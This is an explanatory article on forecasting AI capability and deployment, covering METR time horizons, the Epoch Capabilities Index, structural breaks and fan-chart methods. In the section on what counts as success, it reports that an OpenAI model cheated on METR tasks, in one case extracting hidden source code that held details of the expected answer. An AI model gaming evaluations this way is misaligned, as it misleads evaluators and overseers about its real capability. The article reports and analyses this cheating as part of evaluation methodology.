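# Forecasting AI capability and deployment under uncertainty and sudden breaks in trend

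## What do forecasts of AI progress and deployment predict?

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate what AI systems will be able to do, how much people will use them, and when particular events will occur. Researchers, companies and governments do it by surveying experts, running prediction markets, building simulations, or extending past trends. Extending a trend is the simplest of these methods, but it fails when the trend changes, which has probably already happened. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, found strong evidence that progress has sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined.

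### Capability, deployment and dated milestones

Forecasters who seem to disagree about dates are often predicting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, separates technical capability from deployment and from wider change in society. In a 2023 survey it cites, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines.

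Capability forecasts predict what an AI model (the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT) will be able to do under test conditions. The two measures forecasters use most are the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Deployment forecasts predict how much AI is used. Revenue, user counts and surveys of how many firms have adopted AI don't measure how much work it does. The share of work tasks done by AI comes closer, but few organisations publish it. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has released a similar figure for its own research staff. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of such tasks that AI agents finished without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026)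 relays OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may have come from employees giving the agents a different mix of tasks as models improved. Companies may also be slow to use AI for work it can do. When a new model set a record for task length in May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that the record alone would not persuade American companies to hand over their work.

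A milestone forecast predicts when an event will happen. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, now seemed likely in 2027 (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Sarma and colleagues note that framing the same survey question differently can move such dates by 10 to 15 years.

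### How the time horizon works

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the time horizon in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures human working time, so a model with a four-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person four hours.

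To compute it, METR needs tasks of very different lengths. The original set ran from fragments of programming work that take a person a few seconds to research problems that occupy an expert for eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock, or, for most of the longest ones, METR estimates how long they would need. The model then attempts every task, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

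p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older task set, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the curve relating success rate to task length, which implies that the model succeeds on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop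 at either horizon.

METR repeats the calculation on random resamples of both the tasks and the attempts to see how much the result depends on them. On the enlarged task set, it estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The formula also assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this assumption fails for tasks of roughly two to 30 minutes.

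### How the ECI joins many tests

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems. Most benchmarks are useful only briefly, because early models score near zero, later ones score near 100%, and after that the scores no longer distinguish one model from another. The ECI addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model.

Epoch AI has described the mathematics of joining tests in this way for a companion index of mathematical ability. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the same S-shaped function as before, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. If two models have no test in common but each has taken a test in common with a third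 model, the fit can still place them on one scale.

The scale is arbitrary, so differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the mathematics index to match the ECI, so a score of 165 does not mean "10% better" than 150. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's critique of how people read these measures, gives a rule of thumb for interpreting the differences. Among the models that METR had tested, an increase of about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

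### Doubling times and the logarithmic scale

On METR's enlarged task set, the 50% horizon was under four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and more than five hours for Opus 4.5. On a linear chart that fits both values, the earlier ones sit so close to zero that they are hard to tell apart. A logarithmic axis spaces equal multiples equally, so the distance from four minutes to eight is the same as from four hours to eight. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals therefore appears as a straight line, and a change in its growth rate appears as a bend.

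The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If it is D months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. Estimates of the doubling time for AI time horizons vary. A November 2026 figure of 3.6 months implies that the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, while METR's original estimate of seven months implies a factor of about 3.3. ECI scores don't need this conversion, because they rise by a roughly constant amount each time the horizon doubles.

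### The frontier in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest measurements. By then, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes them from The Information. GPT-6 Astra had scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 164, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these newer versions now top the index, but that none of the six models tested met Epoch AI's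 standard for an employee on its own work. Models also did poorly where METR asked for judgment. Its staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). iXBT reports Epoch AI's estimate that progress has averaged 14 ECI points a year since late 2024, compared with 16.4 since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

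### Forms of forecast

A forecast can express the same quantity in several ways. One example is the leading model's 50% time horizon in November 2027, starting from a 40-hour working week in November 2026. The probabilities in this example are invented.

A point forecast is a single number. For example, tenfold growth gives a forecast of 400 hours, or about ten working weeks. Readers can't tell from that number alone how far off the forecast might be.

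An interval forecast gives a range and a probability, such as an 80% chance that the horizon lies between 130 and 640 hours. Those ends correspond to doubling times of seven and three months, respectively.

A fan chart extends the interval over time with bands that each hold a stated share of the probability and widen further into the future. If all the uncertainty lies in the growth rate, the same 80% band runs from about 430 to 10,000 hours by November 2028. The spread grows from fivefold to 24-fold because the error in the rate compounds for another year.

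A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and its author may or may not give it a probability. The best-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in 2025. According to Naam, the horizon on software tasks in this scenario reaches several months of human work by late 2026 and more than a year by the end of 2027. Unlike a band on a chart, a scenario also describes the events that would produce such a path.

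A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds, as in "400 hours, provided that no government or company deliberately slows development". If one does, the forecast has not failed, because its condition was not met. An unconditional forecast has to account for the chance of such a slowdown, so its central figure will usually be lower. Sarma and colleagues favour conditional questions for policy. They point out that an official who is given a 20% chance of some event learns little about whether a given decision would change that chance.

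### Stationary processes and breaks

All of these forms assume that the future resembles the past in some way. Statisticians call a process stationary if its statistical properties, such as its average and spread, stay the same over time. If someone tosses the same coin a hundred times every day, the daily count of heads is stationary, so last year's counts are a sound guide to next year's. The time horizon is non-stationary because its average keeps rising, but its *growth rate* might still be stationary. In that case, a straight line on a logarithmic chart is a reasonable forecast. That forecast becomes unreliable when the growth rate changes too.

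A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a series. Suppose an index gains 14 points a year and something changes just after year 2:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 100 | 114 | 128 | 142 | 156 |
| Level shift | 100 | 114 | 128 | 152 | 166 |
| Slope change | 100 | 114 | 128 | 156 | 184 |
| Change in variability | 100 | 114 | 128 | 151 | 145 |

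On a chart, the level shift makes the line jump by ten points and then run parallel to its old course. The slope change bends the line, so the gap from the old trend grows every year. The change in variability leaves the underlying line where it was but scatters the points further from it. The central forecast therefore remains sound, but the old intervals are too narrow.

A break in trend can combine a one-off jump with a change in slope. Epoch AI fitted one line to earlier models and another to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It found a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep for the reasoning models.

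With few data points, it can be hard to tell a lasting change in the rate of progress from a one-time jump. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the rate of progress on Anthropic's own capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone would also fit a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. Only the unreleased models favor a lasting increase in the rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence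 METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

A discontinuity is a single jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. The ten-point jump in the table equals less than nine months of progress, so it is only a level shift. A 140-point jump would equal ten years of progress and would be a discontinuity. A doubling of the slope is not a discontinuity, however far the line eventually rises, because it contains no single large jump.

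### Downside risk

Downside risk is the chance of an outcome well below the central forecast. If the central forecast for November 2027 is a time horizon of 400 hours, the downside risk might be the chance that the horizon is still under 100 hours. This could happen if chips run short, research stops producing improvements, or companies decide to pause.

A "downside" scenario, in which AI capability falls below the central forecast, can mean less harm, although the word usually suggests more. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" of a world in which, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Mother Jones quotes him among warnings about AI that advances too fast. Supporters of a deliberate pause, which would keep capability below the central forecast, want it because they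 expect it to make such a disaster less likely.

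## Why can past AI progress mislead about the future?

Economists have long known that a trend line can fit past data closely and still give bad forecasts. *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (Clements and Hendry, 2008) presents a theory of why this happens. It defines forecast failure as forecasts being significantly less accurate than the model's fit to past data, or its earlier record, would suggest. A forecast of a volatile quantity can be far off without failing in this sense, because the forecaster expected large errors.

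### Shifts in the mean or the growth rate

Clements and Hendry trace most serious forecasting failures to location shifts, unexpected changes in the average around which a series moves. In a growing series, the average that matters is usually the growth rate. Other faults in a forecasting model do much less harm. In one simulation, they changed every parameter that governed how two variables responded to each other and to their own past, but left the long-run averages alone. The changes were 30 to 100 standard deviations of the random error, yet the series looked almost the same as before. When they moved only the averages, by three standard deviations, the series changed drastically.

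After such a shift, a forecasting model keeps missing in the same direction because it still contains the old average, so each new forecast heads back to the old growth rate while the economy settles at the new one. Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, which Hendry wrote with Jennifer Castle, gives an example from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster. British productivity growth slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, but the office kept forecasting a return to the earlier rate. A method that adapts quickly to recent data would have cut the typical error by two-thirds.

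The same thing can happen with AI time horizons. Suppose the leading model's horizon is one hour and has been doubling every seven months, and the doubling time then drops to four months. A forecaster who keeps the old rate predicts 3.3 hours for a year later, but the actual figure is 8. The forecaster starts again from 8 hours, still at the old rate, and predicts 26 hours for the following year, but the actual figure is 64. Both forecasts are too low by a factor of 2.4. Starting again from the latest value would have corrected for a one-off jump, but here the error recurs each year because the forecaster is still using the old growth rate.

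Refitting the line as new data arrive corrects the estimate only slowly. With six years of evenly spaced data from before the change and one year from after it, a straight line fitted to all seven years on a logarithmic scale gives a doubling time of 6.7 months. The line still fits well because most of the data come from before the change.

Forecasters made an error of this kind in 2026. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected the rough doubling of pace that it found at Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. But Infobae reports METR's caveat that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent doubling was a return to an earlier pace.

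### A short record of related models

Relying on recent data works less well for AI than for productivity, because there is so little of it. METR's original 2025 report noted that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024. Only six data points supported that estimate, according to the commentary *METR Time Horizons*. Later models confirmed it, but a forecaster in early 2025 had to choose between a long record with an outdated growth rate and a recent one that could have been noise.

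The models are also measured on the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. An error that affected every model equally would move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. But a few tasks can favour one generation of models over another, which can change the slope. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set of tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available ones. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR attributes the gap to how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

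Few companies build the leading models. In January 2026, METR published old and new estimates side by side for seven models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. A decision by one company, such as training an unusually large model, can therefore shift the overall trend.

### Changes in the measuring instrument

In January 2026, METR's measured trend in AI time horizons became steeper without any change in the AI models. METR had added 73 tasks to its test set, removed 15 and revised 53, which increased the total from 170 to 228. On the old set, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023, or grown 4.6-fold a year. On the new set, with mostly the same models, it had doubled every 131 days, or grown 6.9-fold a year. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.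 It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

The enlarged task set soon became too easy, and METR's February 2026 progress report described it as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). In May, METR warned on its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. In November, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at a working week, two and a half times that limit. That estimate can extend the old trend only if the longer tasks used to make it are on the same scale as the old ones.

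When a model nears the ceiling of a test suite, the assumed shape of the success curve matters more, because few tasks are hard enough to show where the model starts to fail. METR's March analysis tested this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length.

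A mistake in METR's own calculation had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, its software penalised steep curves by an amount that grew with the square of their steepness. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so it exaggerated progress. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's January estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 predates the correction.

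METR's task lengths are also uncertain. When METR times a skilled person on a task, the result has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of three of the task's true length, and for its staff's estimates the factor is four. The longest tasks in the set are probably shorter than their labels suggest, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. Most reasonable alternative analyses give results within METR's published intervals, which are wide. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the main developers of the original method complained that many people overstate its precision.

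The largest disagreement concerns what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
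|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. METR does not consider any of them robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because METR relied partly on the trend to interpret the result, the result isn't independent evidence that the trend continued.

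Mathematics tests have had similar problems. Epoch AI had to correct FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems. A trend line through scores from before and after the correction reflects changes in the test as well as in the AI models. Long records of AI progress almost always have to combine scores from different tests or versions of a test because, as Sarma and colleagues note, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

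### The August 2026 audit

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but concluded that the data could not support such forecasts without strong extra assumptions. Costa instead audited the data, which cover 62 AI systems and 144 events, such as model releases and test results, up to 12 August 2026. Costa identifies three bottlenecks.

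Measurements of inputs and of capability rarely cover the same systems. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a public estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model) and a 50% time horizon from METR. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers don't release the trained model, 19 have no compute estimate. All 35 open systems have one, but none has a METR horizon. Anyone estimating how much extra compute improves capability therefore has only seven data points.

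Different versions of a test are also hard to join. Costa took seven systems that METR had measured on both its old and new task sets and fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = α + β log₂(old horizon)

If β were 1, switching to the new tasks would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Costa estimated β at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old tasks corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones. Seven systems are too few to estimate β precisely. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from β = 1 would take about 31 systems.

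METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. These results share tasks and methods, so they are not 52 independent confirmations of a trend.

The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose many of the systems for an analysis of compute and capability, so the 73% describes only this sample. The 52 results also appear to be 26 AI models counted twice, once at the 50% success rate and once at 80%. Counting each model once would lower METR's share to about 58%. The choice of sample is less likely to explain the shortage of compute figures, which reflects what companies disclose. The audit includes several closed models released in 2026, and none has a public compute estimate. Costa still considers forecasting possible if forecasters state which version of a test a forecast date depends on and how the older results connect to that version.

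### Inputs that may not keep growing

AI models improve because companies put more compute, data and research into them, so a trend plotted against dates holds only while those inputs keep growing as before. Suppose each doubling of training compute adds the same number of points to a capability index, and companies double their compute every six months. If they can later afford to double it only once a year, the index will rise half as fast, even though each doubling still adds as many points. Castle and Hendry make the general point that an incomplete forecasting model can be accurate until something it leaves out changes.

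Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that the strong results of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic released in spring 2026, might reflect such a temporary boost, an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was later confident that Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

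METR also saw no evidence that compute, data or algorithms would become a major bottleneck in the next 12 months. But its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and Infobae reports that METR is not confident in this conclusion.

### How people react to policies and forecasts

A trend also depends on how people behave, and a new policy can change their behaviour. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas used this point to criticise how economists predicted the effects of government policy. His argument became known as the Lucas critique.

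The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the relationship depended on people not expecting the inflation. Once a government aims for higher inflation, workers and employers come to expect it and build it into wages, so employers no longer have a reason to hire more people.

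An economist estimates y = F(x, θ), where y is the outcome, x stands for current conditions and θ describes how people respond to them. The economist then uses the same θ to predict the effects of a different policy. Lucas objected that θ depends on the policy. He thought this seldom mattered for short-term forecasts but made comparisons between policies invalid.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a government policy broke the established relationship between output and unemployment in Britain. When output collapsed in 2020, Castle and Hendry's model, estimated from earlier data, predicted a large jump in unemployment. Unemployment rose far less than predicted because the government's furlough scheme protected people's jobs. The forecasts became accurate again once the model included the scheme's effect.

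The past pace of AI progress reflects what companies did under past rules and expectations. If a government limited training compute, a forecaster could not predict the effect just by putting a lower compute figure into the past relationship between compute and capability. Companies might respond by working harder to get more capability from each unit of compute, which would change that relationship.

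Forecasts can change behaviour even without a new policy. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. METR was still investigating Anthropic at the time. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. If companies slowed down because they expected dangerously fast progress, they would help prevent the progress they expected. METR's findings for October showed little sign of such a slowdown.

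Information about rapid progress can also speed up competitors. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said details were redacted from METR's report partly because they were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

### Trends that have lasted

Some AI trends have survived many changes in how companies build AI models, which supports extrapolation. From GPT-2 in 2019 to reasoning models, the time horizon measured by METR doubled about every seven months. METR's tests of new models during 2025 were consistent with that trend. METR has also found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, although the horizons themselves differ. Clements and Hendry's simulation suggests how such a trend can last, since the processes behind a series can change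 a great deal without disturbing a forecast if the average stays the same.

This record is a good reason to doubt that progress will stop whenever one technique runs out, but we can't tell from it how fast progress will be. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 196 days. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the earliest models in the series. Recent progress has been faster than the seven-month average. On the new tasks, the doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

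The choice of growth rate can change a forecast date more than a large error in measuring one model's time horizon. If a model's true horizon is half the measured one, a forecast based on the measurement will be too early by one doubling time, which is a little over four months if the horizon doubles every 131 days. A tenfold increase in the horizon would take about 21 months if it doubles every 196 days, 14 months if it doubles every 131 days and 10 months if it doubles every 89 days.

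## How is a fan chart of AI progress built, and what does it leave out?

A fan chart needs a central path and a rule for how quickly the bands widen. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed one well-tested rule for industrial products such as transistors and solar panels, whose costs tend to fall by a steady percentage each year. The rule also suits measures of AI progress, and a forecaster can apply it directly to ECI scores and to the logarithm of the time horizon.

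### A random walk with drift

In the model that Farmer and Lafond use, the quantity changes each period by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the index score, or the logarithm of the time horizon, in period t. The drift μ is the average change per period. The shocks n_t average zero, and their standard deviation K measures their typical size.

Shocks in a random walk model are permanent. If an unusually strong AI model lifts the index five points above the forecast, the forecasts for all later periods rise by five points too. A straight line fitted through the data treats a point above the line as a temporary deviation, so the next forecast is back on the line. The random walk forecast past technology costs more accurately than the fitted line on average, especially in the short term.

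The central forecast for τ periods ahead is the latest value plus τ times the average of the last m changes. Part of its error comes from future shocks. They are independent, so their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to K²τ. The rest comes from the drift, because an average of m noisy changes will differ somewhat from the true μ. The variance of that average is K²/m. The forecast repeats the same mistake every period, so after τ periods the mistake is τ times as large and its variance is K²τ²/m. Together:

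variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

K is also estimated from the same m changes, and a short run of data can make a volatile series look stable. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by taking the bands from a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles the normal bell curve but has more probability in its tails, particularly when m is small.

### A worked example

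Suppose an index has risen by an average of 3.75 points a quarter over the past eight quarters, or 15 points a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the ECI. Let K be 2 points, an invented figure, and let the forecast run eight quarters ahead. The centre rises by 8 × 3.75 = 30 points. The variance is 4 × (8 + 64/8) = 64, so the standard deviation is 8 points. A Student t distribution with seven degrees of freedom has 80% of its probability within 1.415 standard deviations of the centre, so the 80% band is about plus or minus 11 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, so the forecast for two years later would be 196, with an 80% band from 185 to 207.

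| Quarters ahead | Central rise | Standard deviation | 80% band for the rise | Share of variance from not knowing the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 2.1 | 0.7 to 6.8 | 11% |
| 4 | 15 | 4.9 | 8.1 to 21.9 | 33% |
| 8 | 30 | 8.0 | 18.7 to 41.3 | 50% |
| 16 | 60 | 13.9 | 40.4 to 79.6 | 67% |

At eight quarters, half the variance comes from uncertainty about the drift. By Naam's rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A band 23 points wide therefore covers a 23-fold range of task lengths, though it may look narrow on a scale that has reached 166.

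Using 32 past quarters instead of eight would narrow the fan's 80% band from about ±11 points to ±8. But the extra quarters would come from years of slower progress, so the forecast at the center of the band would be worse.

The statistical model also fits AI indices a little awkwardly. The leading score is a record high, so it can't fall, and it rises only when a company releases a better AI model. Yet the 95% band for one quarter ahead runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 8.8, so the lower edge of the fan means little at that range.

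On a logarithmic scale, a symmetrical band around a forecast of 400 hours might run from 100 to 1,600. The median is then 400 hours, so the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below it. The average outcome is higher, because the upper half of the band spans 1,200 hours and the lower half only 300.

### How the method did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the rule by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, household appliances and energy sources. For each, they took six years of data, forecast the following years, compared the forecasts with the actual costs, and moved the starting point forward a year. The 53 technologies in the final test produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

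The errors grew over time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Successive shocks tended to go in the same direction, so they built up faster than independent ones would. Adding a correlation between neighbouring shocks, with one parameter set to 0.63 for every technology, brought the predicted errors into line with the actual ones. In the worked example, the same adjustment would widen the 80% band from plus or minus 11 points to roughly 15. But Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, and their direct estimates of the parameter from the cost records averaged only about 0.25.

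Before making any forecasts, Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over their full record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop. The hindcasts therefore show how far off forecasts were for technologies that did improve, but give much less evidence about the chance that a promising one would stop improving, a gap that matters for AI.

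Two of their other findings suggest that a fan for AI should be wide. First, costs that fell faster also fluctuated more. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest of all, and its yearly shocks were almost as large as its average yearly fall. Second, the forecasts improved as the records got longer, up to 16 past changes. That would happen if growth rates were stable, but AI forecasters can't count on stable growth rates.

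Plotting progress against something other than time may not make forecasts much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared cost forecasts based on the calendar with cost forecasts based on how much of a product had been made so far. The two usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Compute may predict AI capability better than production predicts cost, but a forecaster would have to show that.

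### Fans with unequal sides

A forecaster may think that a large shortfall is more likely than an equally large surprise on the upside, perhaps because chips could run short. The Bank of England gave its inflation fans unequal sides with a two-piece normal distribution, which joins halves of two bell curves at their peak:

f(x) = C · exp(−(x − c)² / 2σ₁²) for x ≤ c

f(x) = C · exp(−(x − c)² / 2σ₂²) for x > c

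C = √(2/π) / (σ₁ + σ₂)

The peak c is the most likely outcome, σ₁ sets the spread below it, and σ₂ sets the spread above it. The constant C makes the total probability equal one and makes the two halves meet at the same height. The probability of an outcome below the peak is σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂).

In the worked example, suppose the most likely rise is still 30 points, but the forecaster sets σ₁ to 10 and σ₂ to 6. The chance of a rise below 30 is then 62.5%. The median is 27.5 points and the mean 26.8, both below the most likely value. The 80% band runs from 16 to 37, with a 10% chance of an outcome below it and a 10% chance of one above. The fan's centre line marks the most likely value, so anyone who reads it as a fifty-fifty forecast will be too optimistic.

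The formula does not determine the values of σ₁ and σ₂. At the Bank, the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, adjusted the fans to reflect its members' view of the risks. Forecasters can also estimate unequal bands from data with quantile methods, which model the lower and upper edges separately.

### The case against fan charts

In 2023, after a series of large economic shocks, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, made 12 recommendations, including dropping the fan charts. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* quotes him as saying that the charts have "weak conceptual foundations" and get little attention from the public. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios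 regularly and put less emphasis on its central forecast.

In its response, the Bank of England (2024) accepted all 12 recommendations and conceded that fan charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, wrote that the Bank would keep publishing the charts "for now", with widths based on its past forecast errors. The committee would stop adjusting the charts by judgement and describe the balance of risks in words.

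In April 2026 the Bank of England went further and published three scenarios with no central forecast, which had happened only once before in recent memory, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) brought back a central projection alongside two scenarios. The committee stated in words that the risks to inflation lay mostly on the upside, which a fan chart would have shown with a wider upper half.

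Committee member Alan Taylor defended the fan chart in *Central reservations* (2026), a speech he gave between those two reports. He argued that the chart's reputation had suffered mainly because the Bank sometimes got the central forecast or the skew wrong. The Bank had also mixed probabilities based on past errors with ad hoc judgements. He pointed out that scenarios can't replace a fan, because they provide no baseline probabilities.

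Most of this dispute is about communicating with the public, so it has little bearing on whether a research group should calculate a fan for its own use. But Taylor's complaint about mixed ingredients applies to AI. Readers need to know whether a band comes from past forecast errors, the fit to past data or someone's opinion. The Bank has decades of its own forecast errors, while AI forecasters have only a few years of them, so they usually rely on the fit. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which bands based on fit turned out too narrow.

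### METR's range of dates

In a 2025 METR paper, Kwa, West and colleagues used the same kind of extrapolation to estimate when the time horizon would reach one month of human work (167 working hours), rather than how long it would be on a given date.

The central estimate starts from the best model in early 2025, which had a horizon of about one hour. Going from one hour to 167 hours takes log₂ 167, or about 7.4, doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 52 months and gives a date in the middle of 2029. If the doubling time is four months, as seemed to be the case for the newest models, the date is in the second half of 2027.

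To get a range of dates, METR refitted the trend to thousands of random resamples of its task families, tasks and attempts, much as it does for the interval around a single model's horizon. Each resample gave a slightly different trend line, and so a different date. The middle 80% of these dates ran from late 2028 to early 2031.

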